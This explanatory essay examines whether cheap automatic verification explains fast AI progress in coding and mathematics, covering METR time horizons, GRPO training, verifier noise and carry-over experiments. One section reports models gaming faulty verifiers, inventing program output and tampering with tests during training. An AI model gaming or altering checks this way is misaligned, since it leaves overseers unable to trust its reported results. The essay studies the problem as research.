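# Cheap verification and the growth of AI task horizons

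## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved especially fast in mathematics and programming. Researchers often explain this by saying that work in these fields is easy to check. A computer can quickly tell whether a program passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the answer key, so developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed. If this explanation is right, models should improve more slowly at work that only an expert can judge or whose results take years to appear.

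The claim matters for forecasts of AI progress. The best-known measure of that progress, the time horizon, comes mostly from software tasks that a computer scores. Whether the same trend holds for legal argument, management or choosing what to research depends on how much progress on checkable work carries over to other work.

### Two statements of the claim

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei observed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. From this asymmetry Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.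 Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since he lists conditions for verifiability, such as fast checking and low noise, but gives no unit for measuring it.

Wei supports the law with historical evidence. Most benchmarks that researchers have proposed had easily checked answers, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei points out that a benchmark without such answers would have difficulty becoming popular. The historical record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, and it cannot show how much longer AI would have taken to solve them.

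Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view in *Verifiability* (November 2025) by comparing AI with earlier computing. Karpathy argued that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the job's exact steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, it is whether a computer can check the result, because the network can then practise. Tasks that a computer can check "progress rapidly", possibly beyond the ability of top experts. Creative and strategic work lags, as do tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

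Karpathy allows two ways for a model to improve at work that has no check. It can imitate human examples, which he considers a weaker method, or it can generalise skills it gained elsewhere. Carry-over is improvement on hard-to-check work from training on checkable work, and much of the disagreement about the claim is over how strong carry-over is. If carry-over were complete, how easy work is to check would not affect where AI improves.

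### Reinforcement learning and verifiers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which teaches it to imitate what people have written. A later stage, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a very large number of scores, so if a person has to read every attempt, scoring limits how much training a developer can afford.

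A verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is right, removes that limit. Training that relies on one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In programming, the usual verifier is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the output with what it should be. In competition mathematics, it is an answer key, so checking only requires comparing two final answers. For full mathematical proofs, there are proof checkers such as Lean, which read a proof in a formal language and accept it only if every step follows by fixed rules from what came before.

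All of these are verifiers because nobody has to exercise judgement once the procedure exists, but they differ in how much they establish. A model can reach the number in the answer key through faulty reasoning. A test suite covers only the behaviour its authors thought to test. A proof checker examines the whole argument, but it does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician intended.

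Someone also has to build the verifier. Wei describes this as work done in advance: reading code line by line is tedious, but once good test cases exist, anyone can use them to check any number of solutions. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes coding tasks that come with tests from competition problems that only someone with the true answers can check. After training, a model given a new programming task with tests can run them, see what failed and try again. It has no answer key for a new mathematics problem, so it must find some other way to check its work.

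### Checkability as a matter of degree

Work is checkable if an automatic verifier can decide quickly, cheaply and reliably whether it succeeded. Hard-to-check work, which many sources call "non-verifiable", needs expert judgement, a long wait or a lot of money to assess. Much real work falls between the two.

Sudoku is about as easy to check as a task can be. A program can confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are unchanged, and any grid that passes is correct.

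A verifier may be entirely reliable for one part of a job and not check the rest. For example, tests of a software patch (a change to an existing program) can show that the bug is gone and that the older functions still work, but not whether other programmers will be able to read the code or whether the change fits the project's plans.

A program can check much less of a legal brief. It can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the brief keeps to the page limit. Another lawyer needs hours to judge whether the argument is good, and two competent lawyers may disagree. The court's ruling arrives months later and is a noisy signal of the brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

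The choice of a research direction is even harder to check. It may take years to learn whether the choice was fruitful, and nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives this choice as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply. Wei gives a simpler example. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

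Jobs mix checkable and hard-to-check work. A researcher who has settled on a direction still has code to write, and tests can check much of that code. Any comparison between the two kinds of work therefore depends partly on how the investigator separates them.

### The 50% time horizon

Comparing progress on different kinds of work requires a common scale. The most widely used one is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

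To measure AI task horizons, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A typical one-hour task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where no usable time existed. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt.

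The last step is to fit a curve that relates a system's success rate to the length of the task. In the base-2 form that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use for METR's model, it amounts to:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the probability of success is one half. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

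If β = 0.6 and a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. On a 54-hour task the odds are therefore 1.8 to 1 against success, a success rate of about 35%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1 in favour. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5, which makes it about 5.4 hours.

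A slope of 0.6 is realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the original paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. (METR's formula uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 here equals 0.87 there.) The curve becomes untrustworthy at higher reliability levels. It would give the same model a 99% horizon of eight minutes, but METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, estimates that measuring such a figure would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

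In the first version of the paper, horizons had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, since 2019. By November 2026, growth was almost twice as fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

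### How to read a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model works alone, and that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee who knew the project would often need less time. A model's success rate also varies across tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

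Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of curve. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks.

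Equal proportional increases in task length do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR's model assumes.

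The choice of tasks is the most important limit for the claim about verification. METR selected tasks with clear success criteria that a program could score, so the headline trend mostly measures checkable work. METR adds in its note on limits that developers can turn anything automatically gradable into a training exercise. This makes it hard to write gradable tasks that do not overstate how well models perform in practice. Horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and a figure for software does not transfer directly to other work.

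### Level gap, rate gap and ceiling

Karpathy's word "lag" could describe several patterns, and Wei's law does not settle which to expect. Wei predicts that AI will be "much smarter" at verifiable tasks, which would be true whether hard-to-check work stayed a fixed distance behind or fell further behind every year. These possibilities have very different consequences, so we need evidence that distinguishes between them.

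In a level gap, the horizons on checkable and hard-to-check work grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. If the horizon on checkable work is four times as long and both double every 3.6 months, hard-to-check work reaches any given horizon two doublings later, a constant delay of about seven months. The evidence for a level gap would be two parallel lines on a chart with a logarithmic scale, through several generations of models.

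Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation was novel or required coordination in real time. Each point of messiness lowered success rates by roughly 8%, after allowing for task length. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between 2023 and 2025. This is only indirect evidence about checking, because a program scored the messy tasks too. No task rated above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

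A rate gap is a difference in doubling time. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for checkable work and every 7.2 months for hard-to-check work, then in three years the first horizon would double ten times and the second five times, and the ratio between them would grow 32-fold. To detect a rate gap, researchers need results on both kinds of work from models released at different dates, all graded to the same standard. A comparison at a single date cannot distinguish a rate gap from a level gap, even if the difference is large.

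The time horizon is better suited to finding a rate gap than to measuring the size of a level gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people. Errors in the human times could therefore account for much of a measured fourfold gap between two kinds of work, but they are much less likely to explain a twofold difference in doubling time. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might distort the trend.

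A ceiling is a horizon at which growth on some kind of work stops. This could happen if carry-over supplied general skills such as planning and persistence, but the work also required judgement that improves only through feedback no verifier can give. The sign of a ceiling would be several successive models that do no better than their predecessors on hard-to-check tasks while their horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling. Skilled people would also have to do clearly better than the models on the same hard-to-check tasks, because otherwise the models might have reached the top of the scoring scale.

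Ceilings are hard to predict because the early part of a curve that will level off looks like ordinary exponential growth. METR declines to fit such curves to its own data because small changes in the data produce very different end points. Growth that is slowing towards a ceiling can also look like a rate gap until enough new models have appeared to show whether the hard-to-check horizon is still doubling.

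## Why cheap checking should speed up training

Whether to expect a level gap, a rate gap or a ceiling depends on what a verifier contributes to training. That contribution is easier to see in a single update of the model. The usual training method for open models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a small model in mathematics.

### One update, step by step

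Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at each question in a batch. The training program records how probable each token (a word or a piece of one) was at the time.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Within each group, the program subtracts the mean score from every score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
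4. The program makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more probable and those of attempts with negative advantages less probable. A cap, typically around 20%, limits how much one batch can change any token's probability.
5. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts.

In symbols, the third step is:

advantage of attempt i = (score of attempt i − group mean) / group standard deviation

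Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards each of the two successes and weakly away from each of the six failures. (These figures use the form of the standard deviation in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

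A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, so a single success in eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model gets right or wrong on nearly every attempt. Some researchers would drop the division for this reason, but that would also reduce the weight of hard questions with only a few successes, which may be the most useful ones.

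Comparing attempts within a group controls for difficulty, since all of them answer the same question. An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimated the expected score with a second network about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves the memory that network would use but needs many scores per question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Why long tasks teach slowly

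If all eight attempts fail, the mean score is zero and so is every advantage. The advantages are also zero if all eight succeed. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from questions on which its attempts differ in score.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, as do about 53% of groups of 64. Groups with no success are more common on long tasks. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier horizon example, a model succeeds on about 2.7% of tasks 64 times as long as its 50% horizon, so about 80% of groups of eight would fail entirely. The real share is probably higher, because success rates vary among tasks of the same length and a model may fail some of them every time.

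Verma gives an example from training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics. The model learned steadily from the 30% of steps where the reward was not zero, though the run looked so broken that Verma prepared to stop it. An earlier run had no such steps to learn from, because its reward was zero for 156 steps in a row.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that if a model never produces a correct solution to a problem, training on that problem cannot create one. But their analysis treats each problem separately. A model that learns from easier problems may later solve a harder one for the first time, so developers need tasks at many levels of difficulty, including some just beyond what the model can reliably do.

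Long tasks also give less information per attempt. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an attempt has the same advantage. A short calculation and a week-long programming project each produce one score, but the project's score covers thousands of decisions, good and bad. Partial credit can help with both problems because two failed attempts can get different scores, and a program can reward separate steps. But Verma warns that a more detailed reward gives the model more ways to raise its score without solving more problems.

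### What a score costs

Suppose, for illustration, that running a test suite costs a tenth of a cent and an expert review costs $200. A budget of $1 million then buys a billion test runs or 5,000 reviews. In groups of eight, that is 125 million groups of test runs or 625 groups of reviews.

The ratio of 200,000 to 1 overstates the advantage, because the developer also pays to generate the attempts, which takes most of the time in Verma's training runs. If each attempt costs 10 cents to generate, $1 million buys about 9.9 million tested attempts or 5,000 reviewed ones, a ratio of about 2,000. If a longer task raises that cost to $50, the same budget buys about 20,000 tested attempts or 4,000 reviewed ones, a ratio of only 5. Reviewing the longer work would probably cost more than $200, which would raise the ratio. Even so, cheap checking saves the most when attempts are also cheap, and its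 advantage may shrink as developers train models on longer tasks.

The delay in checking matters as well as the price. GRPO is designed to learn from attempts by the current version of the model. If reviews take a week, the developer must either wait a week between updates or train on attempts from an outdated version. *DeepSeekMath* used a simpler training method to compare attempts from the current model with attempts from the starting model. The two did about equally well early in training, but attempts from the current model were clearly better later, once the model had changed.

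Developers can avoid paying for a review of every attempt by training a reward model, which predicts human preferences and can score any number of attempts cheaply. But the reward model learns from human judgements. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey from a statistical perspective, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe these judgements as noisy, subjective and different from one person to the next. A good verifier's main advantage is therefore that its scores are both cheap and reliable.

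### How much noise training can tolerate

Suppose a verifier passes right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b. Right attempts then score a on average and wrong attempts score b, so the average difference between them is a − b. For a perfect verifier this is 1, and for one that ignores the answer it is 0. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts is:

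(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

GRPO rescales every group, so the random variation in each attempt's contribution stays about the same size while the useful signal shrinks with a − b. Averaging over n attempts reduces the random variation in proportion to 1/√n, so with a noisy verifier, n must grow roughly as 1/(a − b)² to keep the same ratio of signal to noise.

A verifier that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a − b = 0.9 and needs about 1.2 times as many attempts as a perfect one. With rates of 60% and 40%, a − b is 0.2 and the factor is 25, about 20 times as many attempts as with the first verifier. At the illustrative price of 10 cents per attempt, those 20 attempts cost about $2, far less than one $200 review. Developers can tolerate a lot of noise if checking is cheap, as long as the errors are random.

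Rad and colleagues predict that random errors slow learning without changing the final accuracy, as long as rate a is greater than rate b. If the rates are equal, the model being trained learns nothing, and if b is greater, it gets worse. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, it switched from improving to getting worse at the predicted point.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that closely matches the 60/40 case, in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, which the formula does not predict. Random errors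 also reduced final accuracy in studies with a fixed training budget. The formula is therefore a guide to how much harder learning becomes, but individual models can do much worse.

### The conditions for checkable work

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for this kind of training, and Karpathy lists three. Each property corresponds to a part of the update.

| Condition | Part of the training process it serves |
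|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is (Wei) | Scoring: disagreement about the standard brings a and b closer together |
| Fast to verify: seconds per solution (Wei) | Timing: scores arrive before the model has changed |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once (Wei) | Group size and the number of groups |
| Low noise: the score tracks quality closely (Wei) | Signal: a − b stays large |
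| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked (Wei) | Advantages: failed attempts can still differ in score |
| Resettable: a new attempt can start (Karpathy) | Sampling: all attempts in a group face the same problem |
| Efficient: many attempts are possible (Karpathy) | Cost and speed of generating attempts |
| Rewardable: an automated process scores each attempt (Karpathy) | Scoring without a person |

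Wei's list has no equivalent to resettability, and requiring it excludes some work whose results are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a salesperson closed a deal, but the salesperson cannot have the same first conversation with the same customer eight times. A simulated customer would allow more attempts, but the developer would have to make the simulation realistic.

Wei's fifth condition is less essential than the others. Most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many questions still gives a graded measure. GRPO does something similar within a group of attempts, as long as some of them succeed. Neither list includes that requirement, although Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve.

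If a task meets the conditions, a system can also search for solutions without training the model. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. The system needed to solve only that problem, so its method did not have to work on others. Mathematical results found this way can therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on other problems.

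### When checking is harder than doing

The argument would be weaker if checking work were often as hard as doing it. The common belief that checking is easier comes partly from computer science. Most researchers in that field believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, are much harder to solve than to check. But this gives no reason to expect that work in general is easy to check, because NP includes only problems that are.

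Checking a solution is sometimes harder than producing one, as the halting problem shows. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Security poses a similar difficulty in practice. A single working attack proves that a program has a vulnerability, but proving that it has none requires accounting for every possible input.

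One answer is that a buyer can ask for a program that obviously stops, or that comes with a proof that it does, and reject anything else, so the buyer does not have to judge every possible program. People often delegate work this way, and reviewing a paper usually takes less time than writing it. The objection is that reviewing would be much harder if reviewers had to find every error, or if the writer were trying to deceive them.

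Training depends more on how cheaply and reliably answers can be scored than on how much easier checking is than doing. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. A computer can do both almost for free, so a developer could easily train a model on such sums. Reviewing a research paper may be far easier than writing it but still cost too much to do millions of times. Answers to competition mathematics problems are cheap to check because there is an answer key. Without one, Kim argues, checking a final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem.

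A developer can also reject every attempt whose correctness is in doubt. This discards some correct attempts, which slows learning but does not reward mistakes. The possibility of deception is harder to dismiss, because training strengthens whatever passes the verifier, including errors the verifier misses, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

### When the score differs from the goal

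Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors by adding specific faults to a perfect verifier for long sums of decimal numbers. When the faulty verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect verifier.

Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. In one version, the verifier passed any answer that was close to correct. Within about 50 steps, the model had learned to get close, and the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then scored 1, so scores within each group no longer differed and learning stopped at a mediocre level. In another version, the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code, which it could not run, and inventing the output. Gupta and Joshi report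 that the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

This faulty verifier made few errors early in training because the model rarely wrote "python", so testing it on ordinary answers would not have revealed the danger. The formula with a and b assumes fixed error rates, but here b rose as the model learned what passed, and more attempts only help the model learn the fault faster.

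Egashira and colleagues planted the faults they studied, so their experiment does not show how common such failures are. Real test suites do have gaps. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated search of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects. For 28.5% of those tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. But a model in training may never find such patches. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming exercises whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet the models' accuracy on held-out tests did not suffer, and the problem did not grow during training.

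The danger increases when a model can change the tests. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving. Most studies in the survey used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may find more faults in the checks. Cheap checking reliably speeds up improvement in the score, but how much of that improvement is real depends on whether the model can find wrong answers that pass.

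### Other reasons for fast progress in coding

Coding has advantages besides being easy to test. Programmers have published a vast amount of code, along with explanations and records of how they fixed errors. Companies will pay for coding assistants. AI developers can also use them in their own research, and their staff understand the work well enough to notice where a model fails. Any of these advantages could make progress fast even if code were hard to test.

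*DeepSeekMath* shows how much the right training data can improve a model without reinforcement learning. Training a small language model on 400 billion tokens of code raised its success rate on a set of basic programming problems from 13% to 40%, while the same amount of general text raised it only to 13.6%. Training on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text raised the model's score on school-level word problems from 2.9% to 20.5%. Training on scientific papers from arXiv alone brought no clear improvement.

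These explanations lead to different predictions. If progress depended mainly on the amount of data, models should improve quickly at essays and fiction, which are also plentiful. If it depended mainly on commercial value, competition mathematics should not have been among the first successes, because few customers pay for it. A field that is easy to check but slow to improve would count against the verification explanation.

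But the causes are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. Researchers can have a model write many solutions and train on those that pass a verifier, so checkable tasks yield more training data. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that a program can score, so checkable tasks get more attention. And a company that believes Wei's law will invest in coding first, which would make coding improve faster even if the law were only partly true.

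The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the reward but keep the data and effort the same. The result of one such experiment fits poorly with the verification explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points on a mathematics benchmark, while random rewards improved it by 21.4, so most of the gain required no information from a verifier.

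This result does not seem to hold widely. Random rewards did little for other model families or made them worse, and most of the benefit disappeared on questions from a 2025 competition. The model may already have seen the older benchmark, because it could complete 55% of the questions when given the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the experiment shows that a higher score after RLVR does not prove that the verifier taught the model anything. Many RLVR studies use Qwen models, so this doubt applies to much of the evidence, including the finding that training tolerates 40% wrong rewards.

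### Making work checkable

People can make a field's work easier to check. Wei's answer keys and test cases are simple ways to do this. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification, is a more powerful one. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

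Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software because experts needed years to write the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

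The proof checker verifies the 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them or test every possible input. But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs apply to 239 particular ways of running the libraries, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library covered by these proofs could still return wrong results.

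Pure mathematics is a more favourable case because the specification can be very short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits in one, so a mathematician can easily confirm that Claude proved the right statement. People have written far less in Lean, the language of the proof, than in ordinary programming languages, so it is hard to explain this success by the amount of data alone.

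Formal verification thus moves the human work from checking the result to specifying it. This saves a lot of work when the specification is short or already exists, as with the fuzz tests. But even specialists make mistakes in specification. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics that found many faulty statements, including some that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. For a legal brief or a research direction, nobody knows how to write a specification that would separate good work from bad. Until someone does, training on such work has to rely on human judgement, a model that imitates it, or skills that carry over from other tasks.

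## Training experiments on carry-over and on rewards without a checker

Researchers have tested carry-over and rewards for hard-to-check work by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing the results. If the training of two copies differs only in the reward, a consistent difference in their scores must come from the reward.

These experiments are small. Most use open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, and another AI model usually grades the open-ended work. None measures a time horizon, so they can show that carry-over occurs and what affects it, but not how many hours it adds to the horizon on hard-to-check work.

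### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on mathematics usually differs from training on conversation in both the prompts and the reward, because a verifier marks the mathematics while a reward model scores the conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model not trained as a chat assistant, using the same procedure and 5,000 prompts for each copy. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics problems, general questions from the web with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests.

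The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was never given a correct answer. Every copy was then tested on mathematics, code and conversation. The two conversation tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, consist of user requests. A judge model compares each answer with a reference model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts the score for answer length.

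| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
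| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier also substantially improved open-ended chat. It produced about 71% of the Arena-Hard gain from training on chat with a reward model, and about 45% of the AlpacaEval gain. Some of this improvement may have been easy to achieve, because a base model often gives badly formatted or nonsensical responses, and almost any reinforcement learning could teach it to answer the question. A model that already works well as an assistant might gain less.

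The rest of the gain required replacing the verifier with a reward model. With a verifier, AlpacaEval scores stayed between 30 and 35 for both kinds of prompt. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3, so more data does not seem to help. With a reward model, the score rose steadily from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended. The switch made little difference on mathematics prompts, perhaps because there is little reason to prefer one correct solution to a competition problem over another.

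The verifier's plateau may be specific to this base model. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics training with a verifier reached 35.6 on AlpacaEval and 69.0 on Arena-Hard, both higher than the smaller model's scores on this open-ended work. The gap to the chat-trained copy changed little, at 28 points on AlpacaEval and 16 on Arena-Hard, compared with 31 and 15 for the smaller model. Two sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend.

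The results in mathematics fit poorly with the claim that verification drives progress. The copy trained on chat was never given a correct answer, yet it nearly matched the mathematics-trained copy on MATH500 and HumanEval. An error analysis found that the MATH500 gains came from better reasoning rather than better formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Alternatively, training may have mostly brought out abilities the base model already had, as random rewards did for Qwen2.5-Math. A run with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

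Mathematics training with the verifier scored higher than chat training on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, by 14.3 to 11.7. The verification explanation predicts the largest benefit on hard problems, because a reward model is more likely to misjudge their solutions. But the difference is small, and it reversed in the 8-billion-parameter model, where chat training scored 15.7 and mathematics training 13.5.

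Developers can also combine the two rewards. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave the smaller model its best MATH500 score of any run, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. When the order was reversed, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. Training with a verifier can therefore reduce qualities that the verifier does not reward, at least when that training comes last.

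All the conversation scores depend on the judge, which was originally Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudged three of the copies, it also ranked chat training first, but by fewer points. The odds ratio between the chat-trained and mathematics-trained copies fell from 3.7 to 2.9 on AlpacaEval and from 2.1 to 1.4 on Arena-Hard. Part of the original advantage therefore seems to reflect one judge's preferences. The tests also involve short exchanges that a person could assess in minutes, so they provide little evidence about legal work or research.

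### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from training on mathematics carry over to a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained other copies on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. A larger model had written the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

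Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7 to 53.8. Scores also rose from 42.6 to 57.7 on graduate-level science questions, from 29.7 to 40.6 on programming and from 37.6 to 40.2 on healthcare exams. A planning test showed the largest gain, from 10.7 to 65.4. The average across these four other tests rose from 30 to 51, but about two thirds of the increase came from the planning test. (Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for the second average, which does not match the individual scores.)

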